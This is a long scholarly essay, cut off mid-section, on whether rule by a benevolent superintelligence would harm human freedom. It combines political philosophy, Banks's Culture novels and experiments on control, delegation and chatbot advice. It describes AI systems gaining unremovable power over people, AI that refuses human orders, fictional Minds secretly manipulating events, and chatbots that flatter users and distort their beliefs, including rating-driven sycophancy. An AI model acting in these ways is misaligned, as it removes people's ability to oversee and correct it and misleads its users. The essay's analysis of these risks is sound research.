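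People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow argues that nobody could pass it with a superintelligence, because people would always have a reason to please the machine, as dogs please their owners. But the test is a better guide to how people feel than to how much power someone has over them. After a few generations of kind treatment, people might be completely at ease with a machine that could do anything to them.

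Sparrow's argument applies even to a ruler that is always right, because it concerns what the ruler could do, not what it does. Some critics of Pettit think this sets an impossible standard. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always band together to oppress anyone, so on Pettit's theory nobody has ever been free. If so, a superintelligence would be one more master among many. But the difference in degree still matters. A mob has to organise, some of its members may refuse, and other citizens can resist, while a superintelligence might need nobody's cooperation.

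### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also make it bad for God to exist. Luck follows the philosopher Richard Swinburne in defining God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would be glad to learn that God exists, whether or not they believe it, must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

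This is a fair test of consistency, but it can persuade only people who hope that God exists. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God. A person can also consistently welcome a perfect God and refuse to let a company or government try to build one. God is good by definition, but everyone other than the AI's builders would have to judge from its behaviour whether it was good.

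Luck then compares two futures to question whether people should want to be completely free. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while someone can still step in for the right reasons.

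The example shows that other things can matter more than avoiding domination. But the AI in it is protecting aliens from humans, which the harm principle already allows, so the example does not support ruling people for their own good.

Luck's other example, bringing up children, is closer to paternalism. Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because without that power children would lose care and intimacy they need. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children compared with a superintelligence. However, children grow up, and until then a court can remove them from a bad parent. People would have neither safeguard against a superintelligence that nobody could remove.

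Luck's reply succeeds against the view that a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster no matter how much good it did. It does not show that losing freedom would be harmless, since people can have good reason to accept a real loss. Sparrow already allows that people might in some circumstances be right to become an AI's pets, and insists only that they see this as a threat rather than a promise. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

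*There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) argues that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. The second claim is easy to accept, because people who did not understand the superintelligence would struggle to tell a rightful ruler from a good imitation.

It may also be hard to build an AI that steps in only for the right reasons. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that traits people admire in one another, such as self-confidence, the pursuit of excellence and a demand for good reasons before accepting interference, would be dangerous in an extremely capable AI. An AI with these traits would tend to gain autonomy and power over people, even if it never made their lives worse. But an AI that obeyed human authorities against its own judgement would be more likely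 to help people who wanted to use it for harm. The AI in Luck's second future had to be able to refuse a terrible order, but an AI with that ability could also refuse a good one.

### Being right and being in charge

Robert Dahl, a political scientist, opposed government by wise guardians, arguing that no group of people has enough knowledge and virtue for the job. This objection would not apply to a superintelligence that was always right. Estlund's objection still would, because he grants that the expert is correct but denies that this gives the expert the right to rule.

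Estlund's point shows that a ruler needs something besides knowledge, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence could have it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund imagines a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, and Estlund thinks the attendant has authority over him whether or not he consents. A superintelligence with a plan for stopping an epidemic might claim authority on similar grounds. But the attendant's authority ends with the emergency, and its purpose is to help the injured, not to improve the passenger's life.

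The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to a wise machine. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by using their own judgement. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that people need not understand such an authority's reasoning but must be able to assess its record. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Marriage is a plausible example. A ruler that was always right would satisfy Raz's main condition in most of life, so on this theory its authority would depend largely on how many matters fall under the exception.

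Rost argues that theories of good government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People can accept a ruler's reasons only if they understand them, hold it accountable only if they can judge its performance, and contest unjustified interference only if they can recognise it. A large enough gap in ability would weaken all three. Rost tested a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements and found deep failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, including the dependence on a single system whose failure would be catastrophic. Fixing the other two, so that citizens can follow the authority's reasons and contest its decisions, would need new political theory.

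Rost's requirements come from democratic and republican thought, so a machine beyond human understanding might seem bound to fail them. Rost answers that existing expert bodies get mixed results on them, and that central banks, for instance, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the requirements are not biased against all experts, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks only a ruler's results matter.

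The legal scholar John Danaher raised a related worry about present technology in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithms. He argued that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and understand how it was made, and that complex algorithms make both harder. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, although the company that sold the program kept its workings secret. Rost distinguishes systems that people cannot see into from reasoning that no human could follow. Publishing the program would remove the secrecy, but a superintelligence could not make reasoning that no human could follow understandable by publishing it.

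Danaher's worry still partly applies to a ruler that is always right. People who want explanations only to catch mistakes would no longer need them. But a prisoner who knew that a perfect machine had sentenced him to six years could still reasonably object that nobody could tell him why. Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that they can recognise. A superintelligence might treat everyone as equals and still fail this test, because its subjects could not see that they were being treated equally.

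### Endorsement and reasons for choosing

Ronald Dworkin's view of endorsement gives people a reason to resist rulers who impose good lives on them. Dworkin held the constitutive view, that nothing improves a person's life unless that person endorses it. On this view, if the state forced an atheist to pray every day, her life would be no better for it, even if prayer were the most valuable activity there is. He contrasted this with the additive view, that good things improve a person's life whatever the person thinks of them, and approval makes the life better still.

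If Dworkin is right, this objection applies even to a perfectly wise ruler, which would know that imposing an unwelcome good was pointless. The ruler could still compel people when it knew they would approve later. Dworkin allowed this in some cases, such as making a child practise music, if the later approval was genuine and the compulsion had not damaged the person's ability to judge. He also objected to removing bad options in advance so that people would choose well, because he thought of living well as responding to a challenge and did not think other people could improve the challenge by making it simpler.

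Dworkin's claim seems too strong in some cases. A doctor who has saved hundreds of lives may become depressed and decide that her career was worthless, but it would be odd to conclude that the career had added nothing to her life. The claim also gives little reason not to prevent disasters. If a machine drags someone out of a burning house against her will, she again has the chance to live a life she endorses, even if she never thanks the machine.

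In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), T. M. Scanlon gave three reasons for wanting to choose. The first is that people who choose for themselves tend to get what they like, as diners usually do when they order their own food. A superintelligence that knew everyone's tastes perfectly would remove this reason.

A choice can also express something about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would do better at picking something she likes, because he wants the present to show his feelings. This reason for making one's own choices holds however wise a ruler is. It applies to much of life, including friendship, art, religion and the way parents bring up their children.

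Scanlon's remaining reason is that where adults normally decide for themselves, having someone else decide for them suggests that they are incompetent. A superintelligence would weaken this reason without removing it. Much of the insult in ordinary paternalism comes from being treated as less capable than other people. Nobody feels insulted that a calculator is better at arithmetic, and a machine that overruled everyone equally would not single anyone out, though it might still make people think less of humans in general.

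### The case for accepting a wise ruler

Letting people choose also harms some people. If a superintelligence knew how to prevent 100,000 deaths a year and people took 20 years to accept its plan, two million people would die who could have been saved. Those who died might not be the ones who had resisted the plan. Children, too, can be harmed by choices they didn't make. They have no say in how adults raise them, so they are worse off when adults reject a better kind of school or household.

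The harm principle offers less protection here than it appears to, because most ways of living affect other people. Mill acknowledged this, but replied that when a person's conduct breaks no definite duty and hurts nobody in particular, society can bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom. But a superintelligence might be able to trace the effects of one person's drinking on particular colleagues, neighbours and children. It could then justify a great deal of interference as protecting others, without appealing to the drinker's own good.

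Many people also have little freedom to lose to a machine, because they already live at the mercy of a dictator, an employer or a violent husband. A superintelligence that protected them from all three might reduce the domination in their lives, even if it could dominate them itself. In a passage that Luck quotes against Sparrow, Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the free republic he described. The lack of freedom many people already face may be the hardest point for Sparrow to answer, since a political prisoner has much less to lose from machine rule than a comfortable citizen of a democracy does.

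People already defer to others who know better. They take medicine without understanding the chemistry, obey laws that make them wear seat belts or save for a pension, and trust pilots with their lives. But airline passengers choose the flight and get off at the end, and investigators and courts can hold the pilot to account. These examples therefore support deferring to a machine that people can dismiss much more strongly than they support obeying one that people can't.

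Some people value freedom only for its results. They want to make their own decisions because other people usually make worse ones for them, and they would gladly defer to something that reliably made better ones. Hayek's remark about omniscient rulers comes close to this view. If hedonism is the correct theory of well-being, a perfect ruler would take nothing of value from these people unless losing control made them unhappy. They may still oppose handing over power in practice, because they might be unable to take it back if the machine stopped acting in their interest. That objection would not apply to a ruler that was certain to stay good.

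People might also choose such a ruler freely. Rost describes how legislators who saw a superintelligence do well in one area could give it another, each time by an ordinary democratic vote, until little remained for people to decide. Mill denied that a person could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A society that permanently handed over power would be doing something similar, and would also be deciding for later generations who had no vote.

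### The Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined rulers about as wise and kind as anyone has described. His novels are set in the Culture, a society of thirty trillion people whose ships and larger habitats are mostly run by superintelligent machines called Minds. His 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* describes people who live in good health for three and a half to four centuries, without money or compulsory work. There are no laws. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and everyone affected, human or machine, can take part. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Anyone may leave, but those who do lose access to the Culture's technology.

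Mill could find little paternalism to object to in the Culture, the AI-run society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Nobody there has to do anything for their own good, and the slap-drone, a machine that follows a killer to prevent another murder, protects other people. Ronald Dworkin's requirement that people endorse their own lives also seems satisfied, because most do and the rest can leave. However, the Culture's citizens are taught throughout their lives how lucky they are, so their approval is weaker evidence than it looks.

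On Pettit's theory, the people of the Culture are not free. Banks describes the humans on its starships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and writes that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen to them. Machines carry out most of what people vote for, so the votes count only as long as the Minds respect them. In the novel *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel species into a war to reform it, and the humans of the Culture cannot hold the Minds to account. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale, and suggests that this philosophy may itself provide grounds for criticising the Culture.

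Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* argues that the Minds' existence would be the Culture's main problem even if they never meddled. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. People in the Culture who want something ask a Mind for it, and the difficult games they play have no lasting consequences. Many get a sense of purpose from the Culture's work helping less fortunate civilisations, but the Minds could do that work better and faster alone.

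*Amputation of Destiny* asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds. If they would, the Minds are a drawback, and the same objection applies to any ruler, even one that is always right and never interferes. Yudkowsky does not reject superintelligence altogether, but he would rather begin with a system that is not conscious and let existing people grow more intelligent, at a pace that is good for them, before they decide what other minds to create.

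Some readers replied that the Culture needs its Minds to protect it from would-be tyrants. Another pointed out that if people could become far more intelligent, somebody would do it first and overshadow everyone else. A machine could leave people with just as little to do even if it were not conscious. Hardly anyone plays a major part in history now, and a nurse or a gardener can have an excellent life without being the most capable person in the world, or even in their neighborhood.

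It is harder to be content with a minor role when someone else can decide how everything turns out, as the Minds can. If the Culture's people could dismiss the Minds and had to make some decisions with lasting consequences themselves, that would answer much of both Pettit's and Yudkowsky's objections. But people would also make some serious mistakes that the Minds could have prevented.

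## Experiments and surveys on what deciding for oneself is worth to people

A ruler that prevented people's mistakes would also take decisions away from them, and economists have tried to measure how much people mind that loss. People usually want to choose because they expect a better result, so researchers have to separate this motive from any value people place on choosing itself.

### What people pay to keep a decision

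Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. If they had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. Overconfidence does not explain the difference, because the 56.4% is based on participants' own estimates. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

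Suppose a woman can win $20 by betting that either she or her partner will answer a question correctly. She thinks she has a 50% chance and her partner has a 53% chance, so betting on herself is worth $10 on average and betting on her partner is worth $10.60. A 2012 version of *The Control Premium* puts the most an average participant would give up to keep control at between $0.62 and $1.19, so a typical participant would bet on herself and give up 60 cents on average. If her partner's chance were 60%, keeping control would cost $2 on average, and she would bet on her partner.

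In the 2012 version, people almost always took the better bet when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points. Only 26 of the 83 participants who could pay for control ever did.

Relying on a partner's quiz answer is not much like obeying someone. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied the power to decide more directly. They paired each "principal" with an "agent". Whoever held the right to decide chose one of two projects and how much effort to pay for, and more effort made success more likely. The principal could hand over the decision on condition that the agent put in a minimum amount of effort. The lowest minimum a principal would accept was the level of effort at which keeping the decision and handing it over seemed equally good.

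Bartling and colleagues later offered the principals two lotteries with no decision attached. One had the same chances and payoffs as keeping the decision, and the second had the same as giving it away. If the principals had cared only about money and risk, they would have valued the two equally. On average they valued the second about 17% more. So a principal who could get a gamble worth 100 points by keeping control would typically have handed over the decision only for a gamble worth about 117, and would have turned down one worth 110, giving up 10 points in value.

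Skill and effort complicate both experiments, since some people enjoy answering a question or running a project. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) removed skill and effort from the decision. They asked 1,422 people online to choose repeatedly between two lotteries, adjusting one until each person liked both about equally. They then measured how much each person would pay to pick a lottery rather than have somebody else pick. Since each person liked the two lotteries about equally, anyone who paid must have wanted the choice itself.

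People would pay an average of 5% of the lottery's value to choose for themselves. About 54% would pay to choose, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. With a lottery worth $10, those who wanted to choose would give up about $1.40 on average, and those who didn't want to choose would give up about 90 cents. A ruler that took over everyone's decisions would therefore benefit some people, at least in small matters.

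On average, people paid half as much to decide for themselves when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person. Some of what they pay for may therefore be freedom from another person's will. It is unclear whether people would treat a superintelligence more like a person or a coin toss. It would make judgements as a person does, but people might not resent it as they would resent a stranger.

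*A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) used a similar method with the general population of nine countries. The desire to choose was widespread but varied greatly between countries, and it was stronger in people who valued self-reliance. Some societies might teach people to want control, or others might teach them to do without it.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

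Control may also change how people behave. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether a rule works better when people have voted for it. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play a game in pairs. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other got 10. Defecting therefore earned more points whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round only 7% of players were cooperating.

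The groups then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. The fine made cooperating the better choice only for a player who was at least 94% sure that the other would cooperate. At 90%, cooperating earned 46 points on average and defecting earned 47.2. At 95%, cooperating earned 48 and defecting earned 47.6.

Groups that vote for a fine contain more people who want to cooperate, so they would probably cooperate more than groups that had the fine imposed on them, even if voting had no effect. To remove this selection effect, Dal Bó and colleagues had everyone vote and then used a computer to determine at random whether a group's votes counted. If they didn't, the computer also determined at random whether the group got the fine. The players learned what had happened. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and were playing under the same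 fine, according to whether their group had chosen it or the computer had imposed it.

The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round under the fine.

| How the group got the fine | People who had voted for it | People who had voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| By its own vote | 82% | 41% |
| From the computer | 58% | 42% |

Among people who wanted the fine, cooperation was 24 points higher when their group had voted it in. Among those who had opposed it, how the fine was introduced made no difference in that round. Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and only 4 to differences between the people in the two sets of groups.

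Players can also infer from a successful vote that others in their group want to cooperate. To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers recruited 148 more students. In most of these groups the computer imposed the fine, and some players learned that at least two members of their group had voted for it. Supporters of the fine who knew this cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below 82%. The information accounted for about a fifth of the original effect. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that choosing a rule together may help establish a norm of cooperation.

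The difference could decide whether a rule does any good. At the first-round rates, members of a group made up entirely of people who wanted the fine would earn about 43 points each per round if they had voted it in, and about 38 if the computer had imposed it. They would have earned 40 if everybody had defected. The imposed fine would therefore have left them slightly worse off than no cooperation at all, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses so much.

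A superintelligence that imposed an excellent arrangement might therefore get worse results than if people had chosen the arrangement themselves. This matters most where people have to trust one another, as in sharing a household or paying taxes honestly. It matters much less for clean water, which protects people no matter who decided to provide it. The computer in the experiment chose at random and had no reasons to give. People might cooperate more if a ruler explained why its rule was good, but Dal Bó and colleagues did not test that.

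### Overruled voters and later generations

Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) reviewed experiments on cooperation and found many in which chosen rules worked better than imposed ones, but also about a dozen with mixed or no clear effects and a few with negative ones. They conclude that the benefit is not established as a general fact. In one experiment, when a group voted for a penalty, the vote led supporters to contribute more to a common fund but led the overruled minority to contribute less by about as much. Culture may also matter, since a vote seems to make a rule more legitimate in some places than in others.

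Group size also matters. Markussen and Tyran describe an experiment in which voting helped groups of two or four much more than groups of ten. People in a group of four can learn something about each other from how each one votes, which is hardly possible among forty million voters, so there is reason to doubt that a national referendum would have the effect found in a group of four students.

In *The Democracy Effect* (2019), Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei reanalyzed the 2010 data with a different statistical method and again found the effect. They did not find it in a new experiment where each person worked alone and earned nothing from other people's effort. This fits the idea that choosing a rule together mainly helps when people depend on one another.

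In *Inherited Institutions*, a first group of players voted on a rule and a second group inherited the result. The first group cooperated more under a rule it had chosen than under one imposed at random. The second group cooperated no more when its predecessors had chosen the rule than when it had been imposed on them. The second group did not know how well the first had cooperated, whereas people in a real society would know some of their history. But if the result holds more widely, a generation that voted for a superintelligence's design could not pass on the benefit of having chosen it. Its children would need a real chance to choose again, which they would not have under lock-in.

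### Choice in nursing homes

The best-known studies of how control affects people outside the laboratory took place in homes for the elderly. One was Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976). The manager of a nursing home in Connecticut told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and which night to watch a film. On another floor, the manager stressed how well the staff would care for everyone. Those residents also got a plant, but the nurses watered it, and staff chose their film night for them.

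Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility seemed happier, more alert and more active, according to nurses and interviews. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents on their floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor.

This result is startling for such a small intervention, and it is weaker than it first appeared. Rodin and Langer originally reported the difference in deaths as statistically significant, then published a correction because they had miscalculated. If the two floors had the same underlying death rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. The researchers also assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. One floor may have had healthier residents or better nurses, and with only two floors there is no good way to separate such differences from the effect of the treatment. The study does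 not appear to have been replicated in a large randomised trial, which a claim about survival needs.

Richard Schulz ran a smaller study the same year with 40 residents of a retirement home. Students visited three groups of ten, and a fourth group had no visits. People in the first group chose when the student came and for how long. The second group had visits on the same schedule and knew it in advance, but could not change it. The third group had visits just as often, but without warning.

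The residents who controlled the visits became healthier and happier than those who had surprise visits or none. But the residents who only knew when to expect a visitor did just as well. In this study, predictability may have mattered more than control. A superintelligence could keep people well informed about what it was going to do without giving them any say in it.

The visits ended when the study did. In a follow-up published in 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that the residents who had benefited then declined, while those in the other two groups stayed about the same. Losing a friendly visitor cannot fully explain this, because the residents who had surprise visits lost a visitor too. In groups of ten, a few illnesses could have produced the pattern. Still, the finding is some reason to think that giving people control and then taking it away may harm them.

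These residents could pick a plant or the time of a visit, but managers and researchers decided which choices to offer and when to withdraw them. If the benefits were real, people may gain a lot from making small decisions within a life that somebody else has arranged, which would support the case for benevolent rule. The decline after Schulz's study counts against that case, because it followed from a decision that the residents had no power to stop.

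### The experience machine in surveys

Most people who read Nozick's story of the experience machine reject the illusory life it offers, as he expected. Dan Weijers found in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014) that 84% of the students he asked would not plug into the machine. Philosophers have often cited such answers as evidence against hedonism.

People may refuse for other reasons, though. They may worry that the machine will break down or that their family will miss them, even if the story tells them not to. They may also prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

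Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing Nozick's offer. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake, and to decide whether to stay or return to reality. If people refused Nozick's offer only because they love reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to return. But 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real life, 87% when told they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and half when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

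Weijers tried to remove the status quo by asking participants what would be best for a stranger who, without knowing it, had already spent about half of his life in a machine and half in reality. Slightly more than half of the participants chose the machine.

These results show that the usual refusals are poor evidence against hedonism, since many people change their answer when the machine is what they are used to. But De Brigard's results don't support hedonism either. About half of his participants were willing to leave a life they had apparently enjoyed for an unknown one, which is hard to understand if they cared only about how life felt. Some may just have been curious or expected reality to be pleasant. Status quo bias may also have led some participants to stay in the machine in De Brigard's version, just as it led people to refuse to enter it in Nozick's.

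Nozick's experience machine still raises a clear question, mainly about contact with reality, and there is evidence that people answer it differently. Its users choose their experiences from a catalogue before they plug in, and can come out every two years to choose again, so they have more control over how their lives feel than anyone does now. A superintelligence could instead give people real friends, real work and real children, but decide for them which ones. A person could reasonably accept either of these lives and refuse the other.

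### Letting AI decide

In *European Tech Insights* (2021), IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Among European respondents, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in Britain were opposed. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of American respondents were opposed.

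The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Roughly three-quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. But most thought AI should have no role at all in governing the country, judging whether two people could fall in love, or advising people about their faith.

IE University and Pew asked different people different questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. IE University offered AI as a replacement for some politicians, so a respondent could say yes out of disgust with parliament. Pew asked whether AI should have any role in governing, without mentioning whom it would replace. Neither asked about a superintelligence with a long record of being right, and in 2021 few respondents would have used a capable chatbot.

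*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) compares what people want from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at work and in everyday life. Participants often said in their own words that they favoured letting an agent do much of a task while they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision.

People can do worse by keeping the final decision for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every participant played one game with an AI that suggested offers, one with an AI that commented on the player's offers, and one with an AI that could act for the player. All three AIs used the same language model, which bargained better than people.

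When players were asked which AI they liked best, 44% chose the one that made suggestions and 19% chose the one that acted for them. Yet groups gained significantly more only when players could let the AI act. The AI's suggestions were better than the players' own offers, but players often changed or ignored them. Players who didn't let the AI act also limited what others gained. When one player let it act, players who were not using it gained about 22% more because they received better offers.

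This comes close to the choice a superintelligence would present, since people kept control and everyone had less as a result. But the players may not have known how much better the AI was, so it is unclear whether they were choosing control over money. They also had fixed values for their chips, whereas people have no agreed way to score ways of living.

### From small prices to large gains

Paying for control proves that people want it, but not that it is good for them, since people also pay for lottery tickets and cigarettes. On a desire theory of well-being, losing control harms anyone who has a strong and settled wish for it. A hedonist would ask whether people who gave up control felt worse, which the control-premium experiments did not measure. The cooperation experiments give even a hedonist a reason to let people choose, because a group that cooperates better has more to enjoy.

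It is also risky to extrapolate from these small stakes to large ones. Someone who gives up 5% of a small lottery to choose for themselves might not give up 5% of their life, or four years out of 80. In the quiz experiment, people stopped paying for control once it cost more than a dollar or two. If a superintelligence offered to cure cancer in return for making some of their decisions, many of the same people would probably accept.

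The laboratory prices could just as easily be too low. Participants gave up a single decision and kept all their other freedoms. A person with plenty of water would pay very little for one more glass, but that price doesn't show what they would pay to avoid having none. No experiment has permanently taken away someone's control over most of their life, and no ethical experiment could.

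## What happens when people take guidance from AI today

People can also give up control voluntarily, by asking a machine what to do and then doing it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Chatbots are not superintelligent, and users can ignore their advice. But users' behaviour gives some idea of how people treat a machine's advice before anyone has shown that the advice is good.

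### A trial of personal advice

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular AI models. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model had instructions to be especially careful about safety, whether it had instructions to suggest definite actions, and whether it could see personal details the participant had given. The ninth group, the control, talked about their hobbies.

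Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Letting the chatbot see personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two variations made no reliable difference.

People followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers used language models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. They may therefore resist unexpected suggestions from a machine less than one might think, although adopting a new kind of family is a much bigger change than following a surprising tip about a job interview.

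The advice did not make people any happier than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice said it had made them feel better, and their well-being improved more than that of people who ignored it. But the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

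Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than nothing, or whether people would have followed a friend's advice just as often. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and they added a filter that blocked harmful advice that 22 participants would otherwise have seen.

AI has done better in other comparisons. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt happier after a short conversation with a chatbot than after writing in a journal about the same topics. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve students' well-being. Its users felt less lonely and more at home in their community, and their flourishing declined less over the semester than other students' did. AI can evidently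 help people feel better when it is designed to, but it is less clear that a general chatbot's advice about a particular problem is what helps.

People pay some attention to the reasons an AI gives for its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. This is reassuring only if people can tell a good justification from one that only sounds good.

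### When a chatbot distorts beliefs, values or actions

Each person in the advice trial had one supervised conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do on their own, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

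AI models rated the conversations without any person reading them. A small model first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or does next.

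The AI showed severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Milder problems were much more common when people talked about how to live. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

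In the worst cases, the chatbot confirmed people's beliefs that spies or relatives were persecuting them, or that they were prophets. It agreed with what users already believed more often than it invented something false. Other users repeatedly asked it for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The chatbot also told them how many hours to wait before replying.

In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages the AI wrote and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell the chatbot, and others may never realise that it misled them. They found no signs of a user having adopted values that were not their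 own, but users would be least likely to notice that kind of change.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports a similar result from Cheng and colleagues, who found that users trusted and preferred flattering chatbots. These chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than other people did, and left users more certain that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel.

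Companies train their models on people's ratings, so if people prefer flattery, the next model can become more flattering. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. People can therefore come to approve of harmful conversations without anyone intending it.

Sharma and colleagues do not count every loss of control as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing important under their definition, and deferring to an expert is harmless if the person ends up with true beliefs and acts on their own values. Pettit's idea of freedom is much stricter. The slave of a kindly master is unfree in Pettit's sense, even if the slave has accurate beliefs and sound values and can act on them whenever the master allows it.

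Some lost skills matter more than navigating by the stars. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. Changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, but the result fits Mill's view that judgement weakens without use, and it appeared within months. A patient is still better off if the AI is always available and finds more than the doctor did. Someone who relies on AI to decide what matters in life is in a worse position, because they may lose the ability to tell whether it is deciding well.

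### How persuasive AI has become

AI can also change the minds of people who disagree with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in typed conversations with participants, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

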